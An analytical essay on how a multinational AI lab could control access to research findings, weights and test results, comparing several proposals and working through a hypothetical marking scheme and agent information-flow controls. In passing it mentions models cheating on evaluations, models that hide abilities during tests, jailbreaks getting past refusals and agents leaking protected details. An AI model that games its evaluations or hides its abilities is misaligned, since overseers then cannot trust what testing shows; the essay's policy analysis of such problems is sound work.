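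A joint AI lab might have no paying customers, so members shut out by the host could wait much longer. A time limit would help them. For example, the host could suspend access immediately but would need the other members' agreement to extend the suspension beyond seven days. Under that rule, the order of 12 June would have lapsed on 19 June, a week before Lutnick let the first organisations back in, unless the allies had agreed to extend it.

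## What joint AI projects say about who sees the results

Most people who propose a joint AI project want its members to have something more dependable than permission to use an American company's model. Washington withdrew that permission overnight in June 2026. Their plans cover money and chips in some detail, but usually include only a sentence or two on who would see the research.

One of the fullest plans would leave the United States in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the American government, its allies and leading Western AI companies to build huge computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Its examples of allies include Britain, Canada, Australia, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country it doesn't mention.

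Another plan, led from Oxford, is for countries that would otherwise depend on the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls them "AI bridge powers", which have talent, data and computers, but too little of each to keep up with the frontier alone. In *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 post from Uppsala University, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that Sweden should join such a partnership. Both contributed to the Oxford blueprint, so their support for it isn't independent.

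### Where the computers would be and who would hold the weights

Belfield would put the clusters in the United States and have the American national security community run their physical, cyber and personnel security. He expects that spreading the work over several countries would cost more and be harder to secure. In one experiment he cites, a small model was 1.7 to 2.3 times slower to train across separate sites. He also thinks one site would make it easier to convince rivals that nobody was running a secret training project.

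He describes two ways of giving members access to a finished model. Members could send requests to the central project over a network, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. A licensee could adapt the model to local needs and offer it to others in its country. Inspectors would check that licensees did not copy the weights or retrain the model in dangerous ways.

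Only the second option would protect members from a sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026. Belfield compares this option to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations in many countries, but inspection would be harder than the comparison suggests. Inspectors can discover that fuel is missing by weighing it, but they have no similar way to discover that a model has been copied, because the original is still there.

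The Oxford blueprint argues that leading researchers need to work close together, so it proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Members could rent computers from outsiders at first, but they should rely as little as possible on machines that are foreign-owned or in non-member countries. The founding members would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally for all members, release them openly or combine these methods. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration, but it doesn't specify whether a licence would include a copy of the weights.

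Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put more hope in distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on the same model. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the newest techniques working at the scale of the largest frontier models. They also don't discuss who would hold the weights. In many versions of distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model and regularly exchanges updates with the others, so every country with a site would have the weights on its soil by default. A thief could then target the least secure site.

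Training data is easier to keep within one country. Abecassis and colleagues mention work by French and British institutions on federated learning, in which each computing centre contributes to a shared training run without handing over its data. A British centre could use hospital records to improve a joint model while keeping the records in Britain. This gives the owner of the data a kind of originator control that doesn't depend on anyone obeying a label. The control is incomplete, because a model can sometimes reveal details of its training data.

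### Who would see the research

Belfield says more about what rival states might see than about what allied researchers would. He points out that a joint project would have to tell its participants when a large training run was due, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which datasets it would use. The project could share some of this, along with redacted safety test results, to reassure a rival such as China. An ally would therefore at least know that a run was under way, but Belfield doesn't say whether it would also get the training methods or the full test records.

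He comes closest to a rule in his comparison with the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that built the F-35 warplane. Its foreign partners belong to three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon they get access. Tiers are simple, and a country knows what it is buying. They are less suitable for warnings, because if the lab's model found a serious flaw in software that Canadian hospitals use, Canada should hear about it quickly even if it had paid for the lowest tier.

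Staff rules could restrict access as much as any tier. Belfield thinks protecting a frontier model from hostile states would require the conditions of a secret government facility, such as intrusive vetting and windowless rooms. He notes that many such facilities employ only citizens, and some only people born in the country. He presents this as a difficult change for AI companies. It could be worse for a joint lab, because a citizens-only rule would bar British scientists from a building Britain had helped pay for. He doesn't explain how the rule would apply to allied staff.

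He is more optimistic about the security of allied governments, since the other Five Eyes countries have reassured Washington enough to receive very sensitive intelligence. He also warns against excessive secrecy, which he partly blames for Cold War scares such as the supposed "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union. People who knew the claims were weak had too little chance to challenge them. His remedies include protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts.

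The Oxford blueprint covers the exchange of research in one sentence: "Research findings could be regularly shared among members." It doesn't distinguish safety techniques from instructions for training a model, and it lists no exceptions. It proposes several levels of membership, from founding members to research partners, and would take national security risks into account. Research partners would presumably see less, but the blueprint doesn't specify what would be withheld from them.

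Abecassis and colleagues are more careful about commercial rights. The partnership would protect inventions that members brought with them and set terms for sharing those they made together, including industrial secrets. It could give every member the same licensing rights or scale them to each member's contribution. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents. This makes regular sharing riskier, because a patent owner can still charge for the use of a published invention, but a trade secret loses most of its value once a competitor learns it. Members might therefore withhold their best methods.

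Under the Uppsala proposal, members would share costs, access and main decisions, with guaranteed access to the partnership's own models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey don't extend the guarantee to findings, so a country could use a model every day without seeing the test results that showed where it was unsafe. This gap is bigger in their plan than it would be in most, because their main argument is that access to a model doesn't make a country safe.

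Their own evidence shows how much outsiders can learn when testers publish. They cite a June report by METR, an independent evaluator, that one OpenAI model cheated too much for METR to measure its abilities reliably. They also cite AISI's account of alarming behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a cyber test in July. Readers in Sweden could learn about both without belonging to a joint lab. If a new partnership shared similar results only with its members, countries outside it would know less about its models than they now do about some American ones.

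Governments also work together on model testing through a network that doesn't require a joint lab. Belfield lists ten countries with institutes in the network, including every Five Eyes country except New Zealand, as well as the European Union's AI Office. He hopes it could grow into an international agency that monitors the safety of frontier AI. Such an agency would help countries compare tests, but using the same testing method doesn't entitle a country to see another's results.

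### Who could change the terms

Belfield considers three voting systems for the American-led project: unanimity, a simple majority with one vote per state, and votes based partly on funding. He sees a risk that any of them could deadlock the project or leave the United States outvoted. He expects the American government to make the decisions itself and notify or consult the other states.

The allies could still complain or leave. Their leverage would depend on what they would take with them. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and Taiwan has the leading chip manufacturer, TSMC. Washington would have to listen to both. A country that had contributed only money would be easier to ignore, and if all the model weights were in the United States, it would lose access to the models as soon as it left.

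Belfield thinks the allies would probably negotiate terms before joining. That would be the best time for a small member to ask for rules on who sees the findings, because it could still refuse to pay. After ten years of contributions, it would have much less influence.

Abecassis and colleagues want quick decisions and are wary of the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects. Member states would oversee the partnership, and its appointed leaders would be free to run it. A director might decide each week who saw which results, under rules the founding members had written. Countries that joined later would have to accept those rules or persuade the founders to change them.

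The paper also argues that a partnership is less likely than a single state to withhold its technology from everyone else, since its members have different interests. This seems plausible for a proposal to exclude all outsiders, but different interests do little to protect one unpopular member, which the others could still outvote.

### The Five AIs Act and control by the producing country

The Five AIs Act, an American bill, dealt with the control of results more directly than any of these plans, although it would not have created a lab. Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, introduced it on 15 November 2023. Gallagher wanted to stop adversaries, particularly the Chinese Communist Party, from turning AI into a weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence*.

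*H. R. 6425 (Five Eyes countries AI initiative)* (2023), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, would have directed the secretary of defense to set up a working group of the Five Eyes countries. The group would have compared their military and intelligence AI systems, tested whether the systems worked together and planned joint research. It would have received no new money, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for Five Eyes* (2023).

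The bill's clause on results covered "knowledge or technical data" that one of the five countries produced in a joint project. The secretary was to try to keep this under that country's export laws, free from the "jurisdiction or control of any other Five Eyes country".

If Australian researchers in such a project found a better way for a drone to recognise damaged sensors and shared it with the Americans, Australia would decide whether the method could be passed on to Japan. The United States could not claim a veto just because it led the project. This is originator control in which the originator is a country and export law takes the place of a label. It would appeal to the partners because American export rules can apply even to software, and Breaking Defense describes them as the bane of technical cooperation between allies for decades.

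The clause was weaker than an ORCON label in some ways. ORCON also restricts forwarding within the recipient's own government, which export law normally doesn't. A new kind of finding might not appear on any export list, leaving the producing country with little to enforce. The clause also assumed that each result came from one country, which doesn't fit a model that several countries have retrained.

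The bill was also worded cautiously. It required the secretary of defense only to "seek to ensure" the outcome, and the State and Commerce departments, not Defense, run most American export controls. Another part of the bill would have let the working group share its joint conclusions with other allies, but only as the group agreed. Each country would have kept control of its own research.

The bill never got beyond its referral to House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB6425* (2023). A Senate version, recorded in AGORA's *Five AIs Act 2024* (2024), also failed. But Nick LaLota, one of the House bill's sponsors, proposed a similar working group for American "allies and partners" in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36*. The annual defence bill included a revised version of the Five AIs Act, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File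 NDAA Package with AI Provisions*.

Congress enacted the bill as section 1087 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1087*, lets the secretary of defense choose which allies to invite. It covers only defence uses, whereas the bill also covered intelligence, and it omits the passage about sharing the group's results with other allies. The clause on control is almost unchanged, but "member country" replaces "Five Eyes country", so the clause now applies to any ally the secretary invites.

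The law also calls for the group to work on "multi-level security" for training data, which means storing information of different secrecy levels in one system while giving each user only what they are cleared to see. This doesn't determine what restrictions should apply to a model trained on a mixture of that data. If a model is trained on British and Australian secrets, it isn't obvious that either country's export law alone should govern it.

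The group's mandate ends on 30 September 2028 unless the secretary extends it. It is unclear how much the group has done, or whether it exists as a separate body, since the law lets the secretary give the job to a similar existing group.

### The European Future AI Initiative

At a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a joint lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with support from the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), calls it a historic public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI. At the same summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă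 europenii în fața SUA*.

According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, the project will have two parts, a public consortium and a separate non-profit company. The states are preparing the consortium to pool their computing capacity. It will be the shareholder of the company, which will run the lab, hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help choose the leadership and the first research topics, and help write the rules for allocating public computing time.

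The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than a billion euros. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised 800 million euros over five years. This includes computing time and engineering help as well as money, and the announcement doesn't specify how much cash the lab will get.

The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. The German supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000, according to Abecassis and colleagues. The lab could do serious research with the contributed time, especially if it can use many processors at once, but it would struggle to match the training runs of the largest American companies.

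This may matter less because EFAI plans to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research, and isn't mainly trying to build a better chatbot. A model of the physical world might predict what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out.

*Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, in Poland's Super Express, says the lab works on open-science principles. In release-marking terms, that means results can be released to everyone. The founders also hope that some results will lead to new companies, and Libnanews points out that they have not explained how this fits with open science. The announcement sets no licences for publishing results, models or their weights.

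Suppose the lab discovers a much cheaper way to train robots. If it publishes straight away, a university in Greece can use the method, but so can a company in California or Shanghai. If it waits until a European start-up has a product, the university has to wait too. The founders could reasonably choose either policy, but researchers deciding whether to join would want to know which one.

Open publication is a good default for much of this work because most findings about simulation or learning are unlikely to be dangerous, but the few dangerous ones need an exception. A tool that speeds up scientific research might also help someone design a toxin, so the lab would need to know in advance who could delay its publication. A smaller concern is that AMD staff helping with engineering might see unpublished research that Germany or Poland would prefer to keep in Europe.

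The founders still have time to write these rules. They expect operations to start in the second quarter of 2027, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the same date. By then they need to choose the lab's leaders, set up both legal bodies and reserve the computing time. They also plan to admit more states, and agreeing on what new members may see would be easier before they join.

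### The plans compared

| Project | Who hosts | Who holds the weights | Who sees the research | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's American-led partnership | United States | The central project, and possibly licensees in member countries | Participants learn about training runs; no rule for methods or full test records | American government, after notifying or consulting allies |
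| Oxford blueprint | A few core facilities | Founding members would decide | Members "regularly", with no details | Founding members |
| Uppsala proposal | Possibly data centres in several countries | Not specified | Not specified, though members can use the models | Members share key decisions |
| Section 1087 working group | No lab; the Pentagon leads the group | Not specified | No general right to see it; the producing country controls exports | Congress; the secretary of defense chooses the members |
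| European Future AI Initiative | Public computing sites not yet named | No published rule | Open-science aim, but no published licences | Not yet clear; the states' consortium will own the lab |

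## A marking scheme for a joint AI lab, worked through

The plans for joint labs contain so little about individual findings that the founders would have to write most of the rules for handling them. The scheme below illustrates one way to do this, using labels borrowed from the Five Eyes. Its members, findings and numbers are invented except where a source is cited.

The lab has five members, A to E, and A is the host. Every finding has a label that names its originator and its release set.

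| Finding | Originator | Release set | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technique for detecting when a model hides an ability | D | A, B, C, D, E | None needed |
| 2. Test record showing that a model can help a novice make a toxin | C | A, B, C | C doubts the security of D and E |
| 3. Training method that halves the cost of a large model | B | A, B | B's companies want to keep their lead |
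| 4. Flaw in software that controls power stations | E | A, E | The software's maker is in A, and E's power stations use it |

A report that draws on several findings may go only to members who are in all of their release sets:

> R = R1 ∩ R2 ∩ …

American officials already apply this rule to the paragraphs of a document. It gives these results for every possible combination of the four findings.

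| Findings used | Who can read the report |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C |
| 1 and 3 | A, B |
| 1 and 4 | A, E |
| 2 and 3 | A, B |
| 2 and 4 | A |
| 3 and 4 | A |
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B |
| 1, 2 and 4 | A |
| 1, 3 and 4 | A |
| 2, 3 and 4 | A |
| All four | A |

Only the host can read six of the 11 reports, although it originated none of the findings. D's technique appears in seven of the reports, none of which D can read. Each originator made a defensible choice about its own finding, and together those choices produced this result, though nobody set out to treat D badly.

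Removing the host from some release sets would not fix this. If E kept the flaw to itself, a report combining findings 3 and 4 would have an empty release set, and even its author would not be allowed to read it. American lists avoid this problem because "USA" is on all of them. A lab also needs somebody who may read everything, but that need not be the host's government. It could be a small team with staff from all five members, bound not to report home.

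The intersection is only an upper limit, because a combination can be more sensitive than its parts. The *JSON Information Security Marking Standard* has a field where the author explains such cases, so that software doesn't treat the stricter label as a mistake. A lab would need the same field for, say, a report that matches each of a model's weaknesses with the safeguard that fails to cover it.

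### How quickly the common ground shrinks

If each of the four members other than the host may read 90 per cent of the lab's findings, and the restrictions are independent, each member can read only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of reports that use ten findings, as with the ten-paragraph reports for Canada. The chance that all four can read such a report is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. To read 80 per cent of these reports, a member would need access to almost 98 per cent of findings.

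This gets worse as research builds on earlier work. A review article based on ten of these reports might draw on 100 findings, and the member would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being allowed to read it.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption, though. If the 10 per cent that a member can't see all concern software flaws, and each report covers only one subject, the member can still read about 90 per cent of reports. The lab could therefore preserve a lot of access just by putting different subjects in separate reports. For example, it should issue an appendix on unrepaired flaws separately from the test report.

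### Widening a release set

C could write a second version of finding 2, similar to a tearline, that states only that the model crossed the lab's danger threshold for toxins. C would release this version to everyone, and a report that used it with finding 1 could go to all five members. The lab could require this by refusing to file a restricted finding without a summary for the widest possible audience. The summary of finding 3 might have to contain very little detail to avoid tipping off competitors.

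Software could produce the shortest summaries. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft design in which an isolated AI model reads restricted data and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The label on the answer records its form, so a rule can let a yes or no through where it would block free text, because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information. In the lab, D could ask whether a model had passed a threshold without seeing the test record. However, ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so the lab would have to limit the number of questions about each record.

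If C doesn't mind who sees a finding but has no time to decide, it could use a label like RELIDO, which would let a release office with staff from every member choose the recipients. ODNI requires American agencies to report annually on their use of release markings on analytic reports. The lab's release office could go further by publishing the share of findings that each originator withheld from each member. D would then learn that B had withheld 30 per cent of its findings from D, but not what they were about.

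For weights, the nearest equivalent of DISPLAY ONLY is to let members send questions to a model that the host runs. The comparison is loose, because an official in a briefing room sees one text once, while a user can put millions of questions to a model, keep all the answers and train another model on them. The host can also learn from the questions. If C's defence ministry keeps asking about the defences of one port, A's officials may guess why. Members can also lose this kind of access in a single evening, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026.

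### A rule for urgent safety findings

None of these remedies helps much if D needs to know about a danger by Thursday, so the lab could reverse the default for urgent cases as follows.

Any researcher may flag a finding that shows a serious danger to people outside the lab, or a fault in a model that a member is already using. The researcher's short warning goes to all five members immediately. The full finding follows after 72 hours unless three of the five reviewers, one from each member, object. Reviewers who object must specify which passages to cut, and everything else goes out on time. Each government may pass what it receives to its own safety regulator, which avoids a later dispute over the originator's consent.

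For finding 2, D and E would get the warning on Monday. By Thursday they would have the model's name, the type of toxin and the test conditions, but the reviewers would presumably have cut the model's instructions.

The rule requires three objections to block a release because a single veto would bring back originator control. If nobody acts, the finding is released, as in Byman's proposal for requests that miss their deadline.

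Members could abuse this. If the reviewers can read ten findings in 72 hours and D's researchers flag 40, the other 30 go out unread. A limit of perhaps three automatic releases per member each month would help. Beyond the limit, the warning would still go out at once, but the full text would wait for a decision.

### A member with something to lose

Now suppose B discovers that its cheap training method, finding 3, produces models that hide their abilities during tests. The other members should know, because they may be working on similar methods. But sharing the full finding would reveal the method, and B's companies would lose their lead.

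Say B values this lead at 20 points and gains 5 points from warning the others, because an accident abroad could hurt it too. Reporting then leaves B 15 points worse off. If B has a 30 per cent chance of getting caught when it doesn't report, a penalty has to exceed 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50 points to change its mind. The lab would struggle to impose that on a member that pays a large part of its budget.

Reducing what B loses by reporting honestly is more promising. The rule could let B describe the danger and the method in separate filings, and apply the deadline only to the danger. The reviewers would see both, so they could check that B hadn't hidden part of the warning in the restricted filing. If B loses only 4 points of its lead this way, it gains a point by reporting, even with no penalty for staying silent. The others lose something, since C can't tell from the warning alone whether its own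 method has the same fault and would have to ask the reviewers.

B can still withhold the finding less openly by leaving it unflagged, describing it as a commercial matter or postponing the test that would confirm it. To make this harder, the lab could assign all safety tests to mixed teams, keep an automatic log of test runs that every member can read, and let at least one other member repeat the tests on its own copy of the model.

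Software flaws are harder still. If E's intelligence service is using finding 4 to get into a foreign network, any summary that usefully warns the other members will lead to a repair and end the access. The founders could set a maximum time for leaving any flaw unrepaired, such as 90 days. If they can't agree on one, they should openly exclude flaws from the urgent rule so that nobody relies on it for them. The rule could probably work despite ordinary commercial rivalry, but it would fail where a member's advantage depends on keeping the danger secret.

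### Labels on weights

If the lab trains a model on all four findings, the intersection rule allows only the host to have the model. Officials can't get around this by marking the weights in portions, because the file has no paragraph that contains finding 3, and what the model learned from it may be spread over billions of numbers.

The model's answers aren't much easier to label. In the system by Costa and colleagues, a response gets the combined label of everything the model was given to read, because the software can't trace precisely which parts influenced it. They cite a less strict method by other researchers, which finds the messages that influenced the response and regenerates it from those alone. This is practical for a few documents in a prompt, but doing the same for training data would mean retraining the model.

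Some researchers have tried to build access control into the model. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes two designs based on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a base model behaves. Jayaraman and colleagues use an adapter for each group of records that require the same credentials. AdapterSwap has an adapter for each access level, and selects and combines adapters when someone uses the model.

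The lab could train its base model only on findings open to everyone, then train one adapter for each narrower release set. Since the host belongs to every set, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets, so the lab would need at most 15 adapters. B and E could each load seven of them, but E could not load the adapter for A and B, which is trained on finding 3.

This has an advantage over training a single model to refuse certain users, because a model can reveal things it learned in training and a jailbreak may get past a refusal. If E's session doesn't include the adapter, E can't extract anything from it. Because each adapter is a separate file, the lab could label the weights file by file, and could even give B copies of the base model and its seven adapters to run at home.

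The method works best for facts, such as the design of a particular power station's software. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without making the model worse. It proposes controlling the model's internal signals while it runs, and *Permit* (2026) also intervenes in a model's internal representations according to the user's permissions. Neither approach suits a member that holds its own copy of the model, because that member could switch the control off.

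A training method doesn't fit in an adapter. If the lab uses B's method to train the base model, all five members get a better model, and B can still keep the method secret. B might accept that as a fair trade, or it might want to be paid.

### When the reader is an AI agent

AI agents may soon do much of the reading in a lab. These are programs in which a model works through a task in steps, opening files and sending messages. A scientist who works on two projects can usually remember not to mention one to the other team, but anything an agent has opened may affect its next message.

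Costa and colleagues use the same intersection rule for agents. Their software, FIDES, attaches a label to each piece of data and combines the labels as the agent works. Before the agent sends anything, FIDES checks that every recipient is allowed to have it.

An agent is writing a weekly summary for C. After it opens finding 1, it may write to anyone. After it opens finding 2, it may write only to A, B and C. It then opens finding 3 to check one number, and after that it can't send C anything, even the harmless part about finding 1. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that labels can quickly become too restrictive in this way.

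FIDES reduces the problem by keeping restricted text in a sealed container. The agent can forward finding 3 to B without reading it, so the agent's own label doesn't change. Using OpenAI's o1 model with strict checks in force, FIDES completed 16 per cent more tasks on average than a simpler agent.

Strict checks still reduce the share of tasks that agents complete, by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office work, according to Kolluri and colleagues. A person can approve an action that the software blocks, so they counted how often this would be necessary. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, is told the rules in advance so that it can plan around them. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it completed 73.2 per cent of tasks with 19.2 approvals in total, averaged over five runs. FIDES completed 75.7 per cent with 36.8 approvals. Nearly halving the approvals seems worth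 a drop of 2.5 percentage points in tasks completed.

These numbers are only a rough guide for a lab, because the models are old and the tests were mainly about hostile instructions hidden in emails and web pages, not about keeping secrets between allies. The FIDES guarantee is also limited to blocking direct copying of restricted data. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may still learn something from the order of an agent's actions. If an agent opens a restricted file and immediately contacts the maker of power station software, D can guess roughly what finding 4 is.

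Groups of agents also leak by passing protected details to more agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios in which agents cooperated normally, with no attacker. With only the original two agents, this kind of leak was impossible by definition. In larger groups, protected details reached the added agents at rates of up to 52.2 per cent. The overall rate at which details appeared in the agents' output stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent, so someone checking only that rate would have missed that more agents were receiving them.

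Ogundoyin and Ikram then tested a filter, RECONS, that checks who is about to receive each detail.

| Method | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96.7% | Not reported here |
| Remove every sensitive detail the software detects | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS is the better filter, but a 29 per cent leak rate would be terrible for instructions on making a toxin. Of the remaining leaks, 95.5 per cent happened because the software didn't recognise the detail. A lab that labelled its findings when researchers filed them would have less to detect, though paraphrases would still be a problem. The lab should use a filter like this only as a backup to labels.

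Shared memory needs particular care. *PRISM* (2026) describes an assistant that opens a settings file to fix a program and retrieves a secret key, which can then spread to other agents through their shared working text. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that merged memory gives every agent that uses it a mixture of sensitive material from several sources. A permission check is useless if the program doesn't act on the result. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a leak in which the software identified who was asking for a memory but didn't use that identity when it answered. The lab could keep a separate memory for each release set and let an agent working for C open only those whose release set includes C.

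The agents in the lab may also belong to different members. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines organisations that put their agents into a shared environment under common rules. No organisation can control the whole system alone, and their conflicting incentives cause new failures. D might instruct its agent to learn as much as possible about finding 3 without technically opening it. The lab would need the right to inspect and stop any member's agent, and D would want the same right over the host's.

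### The host's administrators and the review queue

All this software runs on the host's computers, so the host's administrators can read any file regardless of its label, and they may be able to alter the access log afterward. To keep a finding from the host, a member has to keep it off those machines, which means the lab can't use it in joint training.

NSA understood this risk when it barred integrees from administering its systems. A lab could instead require administrators from two members to be present before anyone opens a restricted store. This would make it much harder to read the store secretly. It would not stop the host's government from seizing the machines, so B should assume that anything it stores there could reach A.

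Speed is a more ordinary problem. If agents produce 200 findings a day and an official needs ten minutes to label each one, labelling takes about 33 hours a day and requires five full-time officials. At 2,000 findings a day, the lab needs 42 officials. Hiring more people may not help much, because people who approve things all day stop reading them carefully, a problem Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

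Their design offers a partial answer. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, PRUDENTIA can have a person confirm once that the email is trustworthy, instead of confirming each job. A lab could have an official choose a release set for a whole project, which its findings would inherit. But Kolluri and colleagues chose not to give the agent a similar shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. The lab could likewise let software shrink a release set on its own but require a person to enlarge it, except for the short answers and urgent warnings that the members have agreed to in advance.

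### What happens to an unlabelled finding

Some findings will have no label, however good the system is. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 findings a month and forget to label 50, five of which are dangerous to share. The lab would wrongly release those five if it shared unlabeled findings by default, and wrongly withhold the other 45 if it didn't. Sharing by default is better as long as a wrong release does less than nine times as much harm as a wrong withholding.

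That is probably true of safety techniques but certainly false of weights. The lab can also release a withheld finding later but can never recall a leaked one, which favours denial. In practice, though, wrongly withheld findings tend to stay withheld, for the same reasons that unnecessary NOFORN labels stay in place.

The results from Ogundoyin and Ikram are a warning against restricting everything that looks sensitive, since blanket removal prevented most of the legitimate sharing and added almost no protection. Blanket removal is less strict than denying by default, because details that the software failed to recognise still got through. Denying by default would have stopped those too, along with nearly everything else.

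One default for the whole lab would therefore be a mistake. These seem more sensible:

| Kind of finding | Default until someone decides otherwise |
|---|---|
| Safety technique | All members |
| Dangerous-capability test | Summary to all members; full record to the originator and the review team |
| Training method | Originator only, with notice to the others |
| Software flaw | Originator and the software's maker until there is a repair, then all members |
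| Weights | Host only, with queries for all members |

C would have to label finding 2 to give the host and B the full record, and B would have to label finding 3 to share it with the host. Each would be labelling deliberately and in its own interest, so neither is likely to forget.

### Would four colours be enough?

Cyber security teams use a much simpler scheme, the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four labels that show how far a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the standard. The American cyber security agency CISA adopted version 2.0 on 1 November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

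DShield's *TLP 2.0 is here* summarises what the labels mean. RED information stays with the people in the exchange, AMBER within their organisations and GREEN within their community. CLEAR information, formerly called WHITE, can be shared without limit. Version 2.0 also added AMBER+STRICT, for a source that wants a tighter limit than AMBER.

Staff could learn these labels in a few minutes, whereas the lab's scheme has 16 release sets before anyone adds a special case. The labels also avoid NSA's objection to country lists, which was that they reveal who else received a message. They work across languages too, since FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires the labels to keep their original form when someone translates the text.

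Problems start when someone combines two messages. B sends the host its training method and E sends the host its software flaw, both marked AMBER but meant for different audiences. If an analyst in A puts both into one report and marks it AMBER, nothing on the page shows that B shouldn't see the flaw or that E shouldn't see the method. Software can't work out who may read the combined report because the labels don't list who may read each message.

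The protocol therefore works better for warnings sent outside the lab than for research kept inside it. E could send finding 4 to the software's maker under AMBER, tell other power companies under GREEN once a fix was ready, and mark the details CLEAR after most of them had installed it.
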